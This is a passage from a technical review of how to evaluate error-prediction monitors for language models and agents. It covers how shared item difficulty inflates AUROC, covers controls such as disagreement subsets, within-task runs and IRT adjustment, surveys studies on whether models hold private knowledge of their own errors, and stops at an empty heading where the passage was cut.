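In both bands, the focal model fails much more often on the flagged items, and the monitor's AUROC within bands is 0.64. If the bands were based on the true difficulties, this AUROC would be exactly 0.5. The flag improves the prediction only because it helps identify some of the items that the reference models put in the wrong band.

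Testing on more items makes the false result more convincing. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% can have an actual rate of 16% with 3,000 observations, a reliability of 0.8 and underlying correlations of 0.3. The rate rises to 48% if the reliability is 0.4.

Using more reference models helps. If they put 95% of the items in the right band, the monitor's AUROC within bands would fall to 0.55. If failure rates average 40% across items, with a standard deviation of 25 points, and models err independently at each level of difficulty, the share of models that fail an item has a reliability of about 0.71 with seven models and about 0.95 with 50. Adding related models improves reliability less.

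Repeated runs of one model give noisy estimates too. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, with about four runs per model and task, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted each run's outcome from the failure rate of all the runs and got a median AUROC of 0.954. This figure is inflated because the failure rate included the outcome being predicted. Leaving that run out reduced the AUROC to 0.855, which understates how well difficulty predicts failure because the remaining three or so runs give only a rough failure rate.

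A useful check is whether the focal model's monitor also predicts the errors of an unrelated model whose answers didn't contribute to the difficulty estimate. If the monitor's score improves predictions of that model's errors as much as the focal model's, it is probably detecting difficulty that the estimate missed. In the constructed example, the monitor would do equally well on any model with the same chances of failure. Only a larger improvement for the focal model is evidence of something specific to it.

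The researcher can also repeat the analysis with more and more reference models. If the monitor's added value keeps shrinking, much of it probably reflects difficulty that the earlier estimates missed. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend treating the true quantity as unobserved. For a monitor, that means fitting the IRT model and the monitor's effect together, so that uncertainty about each item's difficulty carries over into the result. If there is too little data to estimate the reliability, they suggest trying a range of assumed values and reporting whether the conclusion changes.

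### Items on which two models disagree

The disagreement subset contains the items that exactly one of two models answers correctly. Ashuach and colleagues use it to compare a probe on the focal model's activations with probes on other models. Building this subset requires only one answer per item from each model, and no difficulty estimate.

The Rasch model shows why no estimate is necessary. Let P be the focal model's chance of a right answer, with ability θ, and let P′ and θ′ be the same quantities for the other model. If exactly one of them fails, the odds that it was the focal model are

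(1 − P)P′ / [P(1 − P′)] = e^(θ′ − θ).

The item's difficulty cancels out, so a score that measures only difficulty has an expected AUROC of 0.5 on this subset. If items differ in discrimination, the exponent becomes a(θ′ − θ). A score that identifies poorly discriminating items could then have an AUROC above 0.5, because the stronger model's failures are concentrated on those items. Choosing two models of similar ability largely prevents this.

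The disagreement subset is much less fair to the external probe. Models tend to fail on the same items across the full set, so an external probe trained to predict the focal model's errors learns to treat signs of error in the other model as a warning. On the disagreement subset, the focal model is right whenever the other model is wrong, so a score that perfectly tracked the other model's errors would have an AUROC of 0, far below chance.

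Suppose the focal model and another model each answer the same 1,000 questions. The external score flags exactly the questions that the other model fails. The score from the focal model's own activations flags most of the questions that both models fail, a few that both pass, half of those that only the focal model fails, and half of those that only the other model fails.

| Result | Questions | Flagged by the external score | Flagged by the focal model's own score |
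|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 500 | 0 | 75 |
| Both wrong | 300 | 300 | 270 |
| Only the focal model wrong | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Only the other model wrong | 100 | 100 | 50 |

On all 1,000 questions, the two scores perform about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.79 for the external score and 0.80 for the own score. On the 200 disagreements, the external score has an AUROC of 0 and the own score has 0.5. The own score leads by 0.5 there even though it has no information about which of the two models will fail.

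Real external probes are far less accurate than this, so the effect will be smaller. Retraining the probes on the subset would not solve the problem, because the two models' results are opposites there and an external probe could do well just by learning to reverse the other model's result. Ashuach and colleagues avoid this shortcut by training on all items, but the first problem remains.

They consider whether the gap arises because disagreements are harder to predict in general. They reject this explanation because it should weaken all the probes alike, whereas the external probes lose much more performance. But the external probes would also lose more if the other model's signals were misleading, so the pattern does not show that the focal model's activations contain private information.

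The easiest check is to compare the focal model's own probe with 0.5 as well as with the external probe. If the own probe scores 0.5, the gap comes entirely from the external probe's failure. A better comparison uses a probe on a third model, whose correctness is not tied to either of the first two models' results. The third model should be about equally related to both. If it belongs to the other model's family, its errors will tend to follow that model's, and the comparison will again favour the own probe. If it belongs to the focal model's family, the bias is reversed. Researchers can also drop the subset and add each probe's score to difficulty in a regression on all the items, although noisy difficulty estimates remain a problem.

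The subset is also an unusual sample because it leaves out every question that both models fail and, when each model is run only once, includes many chance failures. Two models that each have a 90% chance of answering any item correctly will disagree on 18% of items by luck alone, and no score computed before the answer could predict which model will fail. A low AUROC on the subset may therefore mean that there was little to predict.

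### Comparing different models on the same item

A within-item comparison uses the same disagreements but gives each model its own monitor score. Among pairs in which one model passes an item and another fails it, the result is the share in which the model that failed has the higher score, counting ties as half. Neither score is at a built-in disadvantage, because each comes from the model whose answer it describes. A score that depends only on the item always ties, so its result is 0.5.

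Even when runs are compared within the same task, a predictor can score well by picking up differences in ability between models. In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, a score that depended only on which model was running had a within-task AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.60 to 0.61 for predictors based on the runs themselves. The score ranked the weaker model as more likely to fail, so it was right whenever the weaker model failed and the stronger one succeeded, and wrong when the reverse happened. On a larger set of 23 models, its AUROC was 0.82.

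A monitor can identify a model or agent from habits that have nothing to do with errors. Shu and colleagues compared two agents that used the same underlying model and solved similar shares of 266 tasks. One made at least five edits without first writing a structured plan in 49.6% of its runs, and the other did so in 0.4%. If the agent that often skipped the plan had been weaker, a missing plan would have looked like a warning of failure even if planning made no difference.

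One remedy is to replace each score with its percentile among the same model's scores, as Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) do in *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes*. A model whose scores are high on every item then gains no advantage. Another remedy is a conditional logit, a regression that compares only answers to the same item and includes a term for each model. It tests whether the monitor helps predict errors beyond what model identity already predicts. In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, the monitor did not help. Adding one predictor changed the within-task AUROC by −0.011, with a 95% interval from −0.024 to 0.002.

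### Comparing runs of one model on one task

Repeated runs of one model on one task hold both ability and difficulty fixed. If task u has f failed runs and s successful ones, and the monitor's AUROC among them is A, the combined result is

within-task AUROC = Σ f s A / Σ f s,

where the sums run over all tasks. This design needs no estimate of difficulty.

The researcher has to compute the AUROC for within-task pairs separately, because these pairs barely affect an AUROC over all runs. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that such pairs made up less than 0.07% of all pairs in their collections of runs. For reasoning models, *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports that the logit gap, a measure of the model's certainty, has an AUROC of 0.799 over all pairs and 0.801 for pairs from different questions, but only 0.583 for pairs from the same question.

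Only tasks with both successful and failed runs contribute to the AUROC. If a model solves a task 90% of the time, there is an 18% chance that two runs will include both outcomes, and a 65% chance that ten runs will. More runs per task also make the AUROC more precise. With one failed and one successful run on each of 100 tasks, luck alone gives the AUROC a standard deviation of 0.05, which falls to 0.019 with five of each.

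The formula gives most weight to tasks that the model solves about half the time. A task with five failures in ten runs provides 25 pairs, while a task with one failure in ten provides 9. Researchers can instead average the AUROCs with equal weight for each task. The two results can differ if the monitor works better on some kinds of task, so researchers should report which method they use.

Giving a predictor the first half of each finished run leaks a clue to the run's total length, which isn't known while the run is in progress. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues therefore cut runs after a fixed number of turns. Short runs drop out at later cut-offs, so the researchers also follow one fixed set of runs to check that any improvement comes from the signal rather than from the change in runs.

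This design excludes model-specific failures that happen on every run, because the model has no successful run on that task to compare them with. A monitor that detected all of these failures, but picked up nothing about chance variation between runs, would still score 0.5. This result would show that the monitor can't detect when a particular run is going wrong. Testing whether it can detect the model's lasting weaknesses requires difficulty-adjusted regression or a comparison between models.

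### Why a study should report two scores

The AUROC over all items measures how well a monitor sorts the answers a user will receive, if the test questions resemble the user's. A difficulty-adjusted score measures whether the monitor adds information beyond other models' results. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues apply this distinction to agents. Differences between tasks can guide how much compute to use on each, but deciding whether to stop a run early requires information about that run.

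The all-items score depends heavily on the mix of questions. In the earlier example, adding 100 trivial questions that the model gets right raises the difficulty-only monitor's AUROC from 0.8125 to 0.89, even though the monitor is no better at finding errors on the original questions. All-items scores alone therefore aren't enough to compare monitors from studies that use different question sets.

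The adjusted score, however, can make a useful monitor look worthless. A user with a new question has no results from other models, and running several models to get them is expensive. A monitor that estimates difficulty from a single run may save that expense, even if its adjusted AUROC is 0.5. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) reports scores for predictors of correct reasoning both across and within questions, and the scores are much lower within questions. Reporting only one of the two would mislead readers about what the predictors can do.

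### What to report

- The source of the questions, the focal model's error rate, and the AUROC over all items.
- The AUROC of leave-one-model-out difficulty and of a text baseline on the same items, including whose errors the text baseline was trained on.
- The number of reference models, any relatives of the focal model among them, and an estimate of how reliable the difficulties are.
- The monitor's AUROC within difficulty bands, or its gain in likelihood and held-out AUROC over difficulty alone, with an interval.
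- The same adjusted result for the errors of an unrelated model.
- For a disagreement subset, its size, each probe's own AUROC, and the AUROC of a probe on a third model.
- For comparisons between models, the AUROC of model identity alone.
- For repeated runs, the number of runs per task, the number of tasks with both outcomes, the weighting, and an interval that treats the task as the unit of sampling.

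## What error predictors achieve once difficulty is held fixed

Published error predictors often reach an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.9 over all items, but most score between 0.5 and 0.65 when difficulty is held fixed. Some researchers conclude from this drop that models have no private knowledge of their errors, meaning that their activations contain nothing about an error that an outside observer couldn't work out from the question. Others think that private knowledge exists, but that models agree on so many items that the usual tests can't detect it.

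### What the question alone predicts

In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) trained two classifiers to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer a question correctly. One used Llama's own activations at the point where its answer begins. The other used the output of sBERT, a very small sentence encoder (22.7 million parameters) that turns a sentence into a list of numbers describing its meaning. sBERT holds little factual knowledge and has no access to Llama.

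| Questions | AUROC from the question alone | AUROC from Llama's activations |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| ParaRel, tested on new domains | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Mintaka | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Mintaka, new domains, no two-option questions | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Explain (long answers) | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Explain, tested on new domains | 0.62 | 0.69 |

On the original datasets, the question alone accounts for 84% of the probe's lead over chance on ParaRel, 62% on Mintaka and 56% on Explain. Some of this has little to do with difficulty. A model that guesses on a two-option question is right half the time. Some answer keys are also incomplete. If the key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, another correct answer counts as an error, and a classifier can learn which kinds of question have incomplete keys.

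A question's subject is a more ambiguous clue. Seo and colleagues count it as information about the question, but some of its predictive value may come from Llama's own weak subjects rather than from difficulty shared across models. The same ambiguity applies to any text baseline trained on the record of the model whose errors it predicts.

They attribute the remaining lead of Llama's activations, 0.06 to 0.15 on the original datasets, to the model's awareness of its own knowledge. Some of that lead probably arises because a model with 8 billion parameters also represents the question itself much better than sBERT does. Replacing sBERT with another model of Llama's size would test this.

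Another result supports the view that some information comes from the model. Seo and colleagues told Llama to answer in one word and used the probability it gave to its answer to predict errors. That probability had an AUROC of 0.73 on ParaRel's new domains and 0.76 on the stricter version of Mintaka, both slightly above the probe. A single probability can hardly encode a question's domain, so it relies less on the domains staying the same. On Explain, where a one-word answer makes less sense, its AUROC was only about 0.62.

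### Predictions from another model of similar size

Ashuach and colleagues compared Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and later added Qwen3-32B. They used three datasets of factual questions (TriviaQA, Mintaka and HotpotQA) and two of math problems (MATH and GSM1K). They recorded each model's activations at the last token of each question, in every fifth layer, and trained linear probes to predict a model's correctness from either its own activations or another model's.

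Over all the factual questions, a model's own probe scored between 0.014 below and 0.021 above the best probe on another model. For Llama on Mintaka, the own probe led by 0.002, whereas Seo and colleagues' probe led sBERT by about 0.10 on the same dataset. The two experiments used slightly different versions of Llama and different kinds of probe, but the results suggest that most of the lead over sBERT came from a better representation of the question.

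Gemma was the only model whose own probe best predicted its errors on all three factual datasets. But in the main experiment, Gemma's activations were also the best outside predictor of the other models' errors in seven of nine comparisons. Its probes seem to do well because its activations contain better general information about questions, not because they contain information specific to Gemma's own errors.

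Much of that information is the question's topic. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns and trained new probes on the result. These probes kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' lead over chance on the factual datasets and 76% on MATH. On GSM1K, they fell to about 0.49, which makes sense because a phrase like "savings account" gives little indication of how hard the arithmetic is.

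Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned language models as predictors instead of training small probes. Given only the question from MMLU, Llama3-70B predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama's correctness with 78.2% accuracy. The two were also about equally good at predicting Qwen's correctness. When the predictors were given the answers too, Qwen predicted both models' correctness better than Llama did, presumably because Qwen answers more questions correctly itself.

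Xiao and colleagues take this as evidence that models have little or no special knowledge of their own correctness. The comparison without answers is weak evidence for that claim, because Llama gets 78.3% of MMLU questions right, so a predictor that always predicted "right" would be about as accurate as either model. Accuracy can easily miss a difference in how well two predictors rank questions by the chance of error, and AUROC would have been a better measure.

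Their second experiment gives more persuasive evidence of how much of the useful information is available from outside the model. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on graded answers from eight models and compared it with versions each trained on a single model's answers. The version trained on all eight did better for every model, with an average AUROC gain of 0.041. AUROC rose from 0.857 to 0.890 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.811 to 0.865 for Gemma-3-27B. Other models' mistakes thus help predict a given model's mistakes.

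Shared difficulty would produce this result, but training on eight answers per question may also have taught the predictor more about which answers are correct. For nearly all the models, the predictor was a different model that read only text, so the result cannot show what a model's own activations would have added.

### What is left when two models disagree

In the Ashuach experiment, two models are both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. When one is right and the other is wrong, the models' own probes perform best on factual questions but not on mathematics.

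The published table gives the lead and the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that it covers. These two numbers imply the AUROCs themselves:

other model's AUROC = 1 − lead / share.

For Gemma on TriviaQA, the lead is 0.034 and the share is 6.8%. The probe on another model therefore has an AUROC of 0.50, and the probe on Gemma itself has 0.534. The next table shows the other factual results converted the same way and averaged over layers. Each cell gives the best AUROC from another model, then the model's own AUROC. Because the published figures are rounded, these AUROCs are uncertain by about 0.02.

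| Model | TriviaQA | Mintaka | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.50, 0.53 | 0.55, 0.57 | 0.48, 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.49, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.53 | 0.52, 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.56, 0.57 | 0.50, 0.52 | 0.56, 0.57 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.46, 0.49 | no lead | 0.53, 0.55 |

This signal is very small. At an AUROC of 0.534, Gemma's probe correctly ranks about 53 of every 100 pairs of an error and a right answer, and its average score is only 0.12 standard deviations higher on errors. With about 1,600 to 2,300 disagreements per pair of models on TriviaQA, the sampling error in AUROC is 0.012 to 0.015. Some models' own probes also lead the other model's probe even though they are no better than chance. For example, Qwen3-32B's probe leads on TriviaQA only because the other model's probe falls below 0.5.

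Results are better at the best single layers, where the conversion gives the models' own probes AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.61, averaging about 0.56, and the largest lead is 0.081. Picking the best of several layers tends to inflate a probe's score, but these figures make it less likely that these probes have no useful information.

Ashuach and colleagues also found that the lead on factual questions is absent in the early layers, appears about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network and then grows. They connect this to the model retrieving facts from memory. The pattern fits that explanation, but it also fits the disadvantage that the other model's probe has on questions where the models disagree. As the other model retrieves facts, its later layers should carry more information about its own success, and that information misleads the probe on these questions.

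On the GSM1K mathematics questions, the three smaller models show no sign of private knowledge, and another model's best layer predicts their errors better than their own best layer does, by 0.09 to 0.145. The other model's probe has an implied AUROC of 0.61 to 0.68. If it measured only shared difficulty, it should score about 0.5 here. The subsets have only 142 to 216 questions, so some of this may be luck, but it suggests that a probe on one model can learn which problems another particular model will fail.

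On MATH, where each pair of the smaller models disagrees on at least 2,500 problems, the conversion gives an AUROC of about 0.66 for Gemma's own probe and about 0.38 for Llama's. Llama's probe therefore tends to give higher error scores to the problems that Llama solves and the other model fails. One plausible explanation is that problems differ in discrimination, so a score for difficulty alone no longer has an expected AUROC of 0.5. If difficulty can produce AUROCs this far from 0.5, an AUROC of 0.53 on factual questions is weak evidence of private knowledge.

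### Comparing two models' own scores

Cui and colleagues avoid the handicap by giving each model its own error score. They tested vision-language models, which take an image and a phrase and output the coordinates of a box around the object the phrase describes. A box counts as wrong if its overlap with the correct box is less than half of the total area the two boxes cover.

Their main experiment has 1,146 items that all five models answered. In 1,224 cases, one model of a pair was right and the other wrong, and the researchers checked whether the wrong model had the higher score relative to its usual scores. The table shows five of the twelve scores they tested.

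| Error score | AUROC over all items | Share of within-item comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Instability probe plus residual | 0.849 | 0.634 |
| Instability probe | 0.829 | 0.605 |
| Probe trained on right and wrong answers | 0.834 | 0.565 |
| Residual alone | 0.747 | 0.599 |
| Average probability of the coordinates | 0.670 | 0.520 |

The instability probe predicts how far the box would move if the image were shifted slightly or the model sampled a second answer. A linear map computes a box from the model's activations before the model writes anything. The residual here measures how much this box differs from the one the model then writes, and is distinct from the IRT residual.

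The probe trained on right and wrong answers has the second-highest AUROC over all items but ranks eighth in the within-item comparisons. The residual rises from ninth to third. A researcher who looked only at the first column would choose the wrong score for finding errors specific to one model.

The exact ranks are not very stable. On a second set of items, the trained probe won 0.601 of the comparisons and came fifth, while the combined score won 0.647. When the researchers also allowed for variation in the training items, the interval for the difference between these two scores included zero on the first set and had an endpoint at zero on the second. The safer conclusion is that every score loses most of its lead over chance when difficulty is fixed.

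Cui and colleagues directly tested how much of the trained probe's success comes from difficulty. They trained a second probe on the model's activations to predict the other four models' average error score, without using any labels for whether its own model was right. Over all items, this difficulty probe had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.84. The trained probe was detectably better for only one of the five models, InternVL2.5-8B, with an AUROC of 0.876 against 0.837. In within-item comparisons, the difficulty probe had a win rate of 0.549, close to the trained probe's 0.565.

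For four of the five models, a probe trained on thousands of labels about the model's own errors was not detectably better than an estimate of how suspicious other models' answers look. The intervals allow differences of 0.02 to 0.04 in either direction.

### How the two measures are connected

Cui and colleagues use a formula from signal detection theory to predict the within-item result from AUROCs over all items:

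share won = Φ[(d_own − d_other) / ((1 − κ)√(2(1 − ρ)))].

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. d_own is how many standard deviations higher a model's score is on its errors than on its right answers, and it equals √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC). d_other is calculated the same way for the same errors, but from another model's score. κ is the increase in the other model's failure rate on items that the first model fails. ρ is the correlation between the two models' scores on items that both get right.

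The formula follows from a simple picture. Suppose a model's score rises by a when it fails itself, and by c when the other model fails, because the item is probably hard. Averaging over the first model's errors gives

d_own = a + κc and d_other = c + κa,

so d_own − d_other = (1 − κ)(a − c). When only the first model fails, its score rises by a and the other model's by c. Dividing by 1 − κ recovers this gap of a − c, and √(2(1 − ρ)) is the standard deviation of the difference between two correlated scores.

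For the combined score, the AUROC is 0.849 with the model's own scores and 0.814 with another model's. These values correspond to d_own = 1.46 and d_other = 1.26. If κ is 0.4 and ρ is 0.7, values chosen only for illustration, the predicted share is 0.66. If another model's score predicted the errors equally well, the share would be exactly 0.5, however high the AUROC over all items.

On the second set of items, the formula's predictions differed from the measured shares by an average of 0.013 over the twelve scores. For the trained probe, the predicted and measured shares were both 0.601. This test is lenient because the formula's inputs came from the same items as the measured shares. When the researchers took the inputs from the first set instead, the average difference was 0.015. A study that has another model's scores can therefore estimate the within-item result reasonably well, even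 if it has too few disagreements to measure it precisely.

### When other models' residuals work as well

In the Cui study, the residual seems the best candidate for private knowledge because it compares two stages of one model's processing. Adding it to seven probes on activations raised their AUROC for detecting boxes around the wrong object by 0.039 on average. Replacing each model's residual with the average residual of the other five models on the same item gave the same gain. On another list of 1,200 items, the gains were 0.043 with the model's own residual and 0.038 with the other models' average.

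This comparison slightly favours the other models, because averaging five residuals removes noise. The gain for the instability probe was 0.032 with the residual of one other model and 0.042 with the model's own residual, which was detectably better on one of the two lists. Still, most of what the residual measures is a property of the item, such as wording that could describe two objects in the picture.

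Part of the residual is specific to the model. Among 559 pairs in which one model boxed the wrong object and another was correct, the residual was higher for the wrong model in 60.8% of cases (interval 54.3% to 67.4%). Cui and colleagues describe the residual as a second reading of the item within the same model rather than private knowledge, which seems right. The residual contains information about a particular model's error, but this doesn't require the model to represent that it is wrong.

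Faulty labels may explain part of the overlap between models' errors. In two sets of items that other researchers had rechecked, about a third of the supposed wrong-object errors were on items with a bad annotation. If the annotated box is wrong, several good models will "fail" together and the item will look hard.

### Agents working on the same task again

For agents, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues held both the model and the task fixed by comparing repeated runs. One of their collections has 80,036 runs of three Llama 3 models on programming tasks. They trained predictors on the first few turns of each run.

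| Turns observed | AUROC over all runs | AUROC within tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| 5 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| 10 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| none, using failure rates of the other runs | 0.945 | 0.500 |

In this collection, a real signal about the run emerges as the agent works. However, fewer than half of the runs last 20 turns, and those that do may be easier to judge. The same kind of predictor stayed at chance for 20 turns on the large collection of Qwen3-Coder runs described earlier. Using the same features for both collections changed the results little. The signal tends to be stronger for weaker agents, perhaps because their failures leave more obvious signs early in the run.

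In a third collection, which covers 17 models, the current run added little to failure prediction once the model's failure rate on its other runs of the task was known. That failure rate alone had an AUROC of 0.894, the full record of the current run alone had 0.726, and the two combined had 0.923. Adding the current run did not improve the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. These predictors used finished runs, so a monitor that has to decide early would add even less.

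The researchers also examined the internals of two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, each of which had attempted 500 programming tasks ten times. Early monitors of all kinds, including probes on activations, had a within-task AUROC of about 0.50 to 0.55. With the Laguna data, only an AUROC of about 0.554 or more could be reliably detected, so a signal as weak as the one for factual questions would have been missed.

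Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested whether monitors help decide when to stop a run by replaying recorded runs under a fixed token budget, with simulated monitors of different quality. Stopping runs early increased the number of solved tasks only when the within-task AUROC reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93. Choosing which tasks to spend tokens on worked better, and it requires only an estimate of each task's difficulty. Published monitors report AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.94, but these are calculated over all runs, so they can partly reflect differences in difficulty between tasks.

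### Confidence signals among right answers

Bao and colleagues measured how closely a model's confidence signals follow question difficulty for other models. They used eight reference models and 500 problems each from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) and HARP. The table gives the average rank correlation between each signal and leave-one-model-out difficulty, first for all problems and then only for those the focal model answered correctly.

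| Signal | AMC, all | AMC, right only | HARP, all | HARP, right only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency across rewordings | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Spread of meanings across sampled answers | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Length of the solution | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Uncertainty about each next token | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

These figures may understate the true relationship on HARP. When the researchers split the eight models into two groups of four, the groups' difficulty rankings correlated at only 0.52, compared with 0.85 on AMC. If this mismatch is noise, the standard correction would raise the figure for inconsistency from 0.53 to about 0.66.

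Bao and colleagues conclude that the signals reflect how difficult a problem is, not only whether the model solved it. When a model solves a problem that most other models fail, its solution will still tend to be long and unstable, so a monitor using these signals will tend to flag a correct answer.

A single right answer is a coarse measure of how likely the model was to succeed. A model might solve two problems, one with a 95% chance of success and the other with a 55% chance. The second is probably harder for other models too. So even among problems the model solved, a signal that measured only its own chance of failure would correlate with difficulty shared across models.

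In one example, Qwen3-8B correctly solved a HARP problem about complex numbers that 75% of the reference models failed. On seven rewordings, it gave the right option twice, the same wrong option three times and no usable answer twice, so its original success looks partly lucky. The high inconsistency score of 0.81 was a reasonable warning that Qwen itself could fail, as well as a sign that the problem was hard for other models. It would take repeated runs to tell how often the signals flag problems that the model can solve reliably.

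### Do models have private knowledge of their errors?

Ashuach and colleagues are right that equal scores over all items cannot rule out private knowledge. Models agree so often that a small private signal would barely change the comparison. So Xiao and colleagues' null results are compatible with some private knowledge.

But removing agreement reveals only a small signal for factual questions, a few hundredths of AUROC, and part of the lead comes from a test that disadvantages the outside probe. The comparisons by Cui and colleagues are fairer and give somewhat larger effects, of around 0.6. Even in those comparisons, the signal may come from visible instability or from the kind of second reading that the residual provides.

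The dispute also tends to merge two properties: whether a failure is specific to one model, and whether the signal that predicts it is private to that model's activations. The GSM1K results seem to show specific failures without a private signal, since another model's activations predict which of two models will fail. A model's activations could also contain a private signal about a chance slip unrelated to its lasting weaknesses.

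There is good evidence that models make model-specific errors that outsiders can partly predict, and modest evidence that models contain useful signals that outsiders lack. The evidence for these internal signals is strongest for factual recall. This is plausible because whether a model remembers a particular fact depends on the details of its training, whereas anyone can see that a calculation has many steps. There is much weaker evidence that models represent their own mistakes as mistakes, and none of these experiments required them to.

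### Simpler controls than IRT or DIF

None of these six studies uses IRT or DIF to separate difficulty from model-specific errors. They use simpler controls.

| Study | What it tests | How it controls for difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Seo and colleagues | Probes on the model's activations | A small encoder that sees only the question |
| Xiao and colleagues | Fine-tuned language models | Another model predicting the same errors |
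| Ashuach and colleagues | Probes on the model's activations | Probes on other models, and disagreements |
| Cui and colleagues | Twelve scores for boxes in images | Different models on the same item |
| Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues | Monitors of agents | Runs of one model on the same task |
| Bao and colleagues | Confidence signals | Other models' failure rate, and right answers only |

The simpler methods are often enough. Comparing runs of one model on one task doesn't require estimating ability or difficulty, so IRT would add nothing there. IRT would help most with the disagreements, where differences in discrimination could explain why Gemma's and Llama's probes fall on opposite sides of 0.5 on MATH.

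DIF analysis could show whether one model family's unexpected failures are concentrated in factual or mathematical questions. The Ashuach study has only three or four models, too few for such an analysis.

In related work on agents, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues describe a predictor by Ge and colleagues that combines IRT with features of programming tasks. It reached an AUROC of 0.841 on new tasks before the agent had taken any steps, and 0.786 from the problem statement alone. That is close to what many monitors achieve after observing the agent.

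### Results on newer and larger models

The tests of activations with difficulty held fixed only cover models with up to 35 billion parameters. Outside researchers usually can't read the activations of the strongest commercial models, so evidence about those models comes from their answers.

Difficulty still predicts many of the errors that AI models make. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026), a score computed with a small model and the answer key predicted GPT-5.6-terra's errors with an estimated AUROC of 0.846. GPT-5.6-terra got about 13% of the questions wrong, and the 23% of questions with the highest scores contained about 66% of those errors. The score also worked for questions in which every term had its usual meaning, so it seems to reflect general difficulty. Because the score requires the answer key, it can help people review a benchmark but can't be used to check answers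 to new questions.

A second model can also help find errors in newer models. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) tested GPT-6.1, Sonnet 5.5 and other models on locating objects in images. In one task, 64% to 83% of a model's errors recurred when it tried again. Asking a second model detected errors better than asking the same model twice. When GPT-6.1's answers were accepted on 93.1% of items, disagreement with the second model caught 9 of its 23 errors, while disagreement with its own second attempt caught 6.

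A difference of three errors is too small to settle much, and the experiment did not hold difficulty fixed. Still, the result fits the pattern in smaller models. Models repeat many of their errors when asked again, so checking a model's answers against each other misses those errors, but not every other capable model makes them.

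## Building a monitor from difficulty, the model's own signals and other models' answers

A new question has no response history and usually no answer key, so a monitor has to predict its difficulty from the text. It must then adjust for the focal model's ability and known weaknesses, and convert the result into a usable probability of error. If the cost is acceptable, it can also compare the model's answer with other models' answers.

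### One formula for a new question

The earlier equation for right answers carries over with the signs reversed:

log-odds of an error = α + β(b̂ − θ) + γm.

Here b̂ is the difficulty predicted from the text, θ is the focal model's ability, and m is the model-specific term, which is positive where the model does worse than its ability and the difficulty suggest. A researcher builds the monitor from old questions that have an answer key:

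1. Fit a Rasch model to the reference models' answers, leaving out the focal model's family, and train a predictor of the resulting difficulties from the question text.
2. Estimate θ from the focal model's answers to the same questions.
3. Train a predictor of m from the focal model's activations, its confidence signals or the question's topic.
4. Calibrate, which means choosing α, β and γ on questions that steps 1 to 3 did not use.
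5. Test the monitor on topics that none of the earlier steps used, and again on each new version of the focal model.

The simplest way to train m is on the focal model's residuals. This uses every question, but m then also picks up errors in the difficulty estimates, which does no harm if the only aim is prediction. Pairs of answers to the same question avoid the problem. If models A and B disagree on a question, then under the Rasch model with a model-specific term for each,

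log-odds that A is the one that failed = θ_B − θ_A + m_A − m_B.

The difficulty cancels out, as it does on the disagreement subset. But there is less data, because two models of similar ability typically agree on three quarters or more of the questions.

Calibration matters because b̂ is only an estimate. Suppose its errors have a standard deviation of 1.44, about the best current result for school mathematics. When b̂ − θ is −2, the Rasch formula gives a 12% chance of failure. But some of these questions are much harder than predicted, and they add more failures than the unexpectedly easy ones remove, so the average chance of failure is about 19%. A β below 1 corrects for this.

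The model-specific term can change a decision, as it does for the earlier model of ability 1, which failed 10 of 25 unit conversion questions when it was expected to fail about 3. Its failure rate of 40% has log-odds of −0.4 and the expected 12% has log-odds of −2, so m for unit conversion is 1.6. Suppose calibration gives α = 0, β = 0.8 and γ = 0.75. γ is below 1 because some of the apparent weakness is bad luck. A new unit conversion question has a predicted difficulty of −2.5.

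| | Log-odds of an error | Chance of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty and ability only | 0.8 × (−3.5) = −2.8 | 5.7% |
| With the model-specific term | −2.8 + 0.75 × 1.6 = −1.6 | 17% |

A user who accepts answers with less than a 10% chance of error would accept this one based on difficulty alone, but would review it once the term is included.

Such cases will be uncommon unless the weakness is large. The log-odds have to rise by 0.6 to get from 5.7% to the 10% line. The best probes on factual questions achieve an AUROC of about 0.56 among questions of equal difficulty. A normally distributed score with that AUROC raises the log-odds by at least 0.6 for only about 2 answers in 1,000, compared with about 70 in 1,000 for an AUROC of 0.63. Knowing that the model is weak on a topic is therefore more useful than most probes.

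### Predicting difficulty from the text

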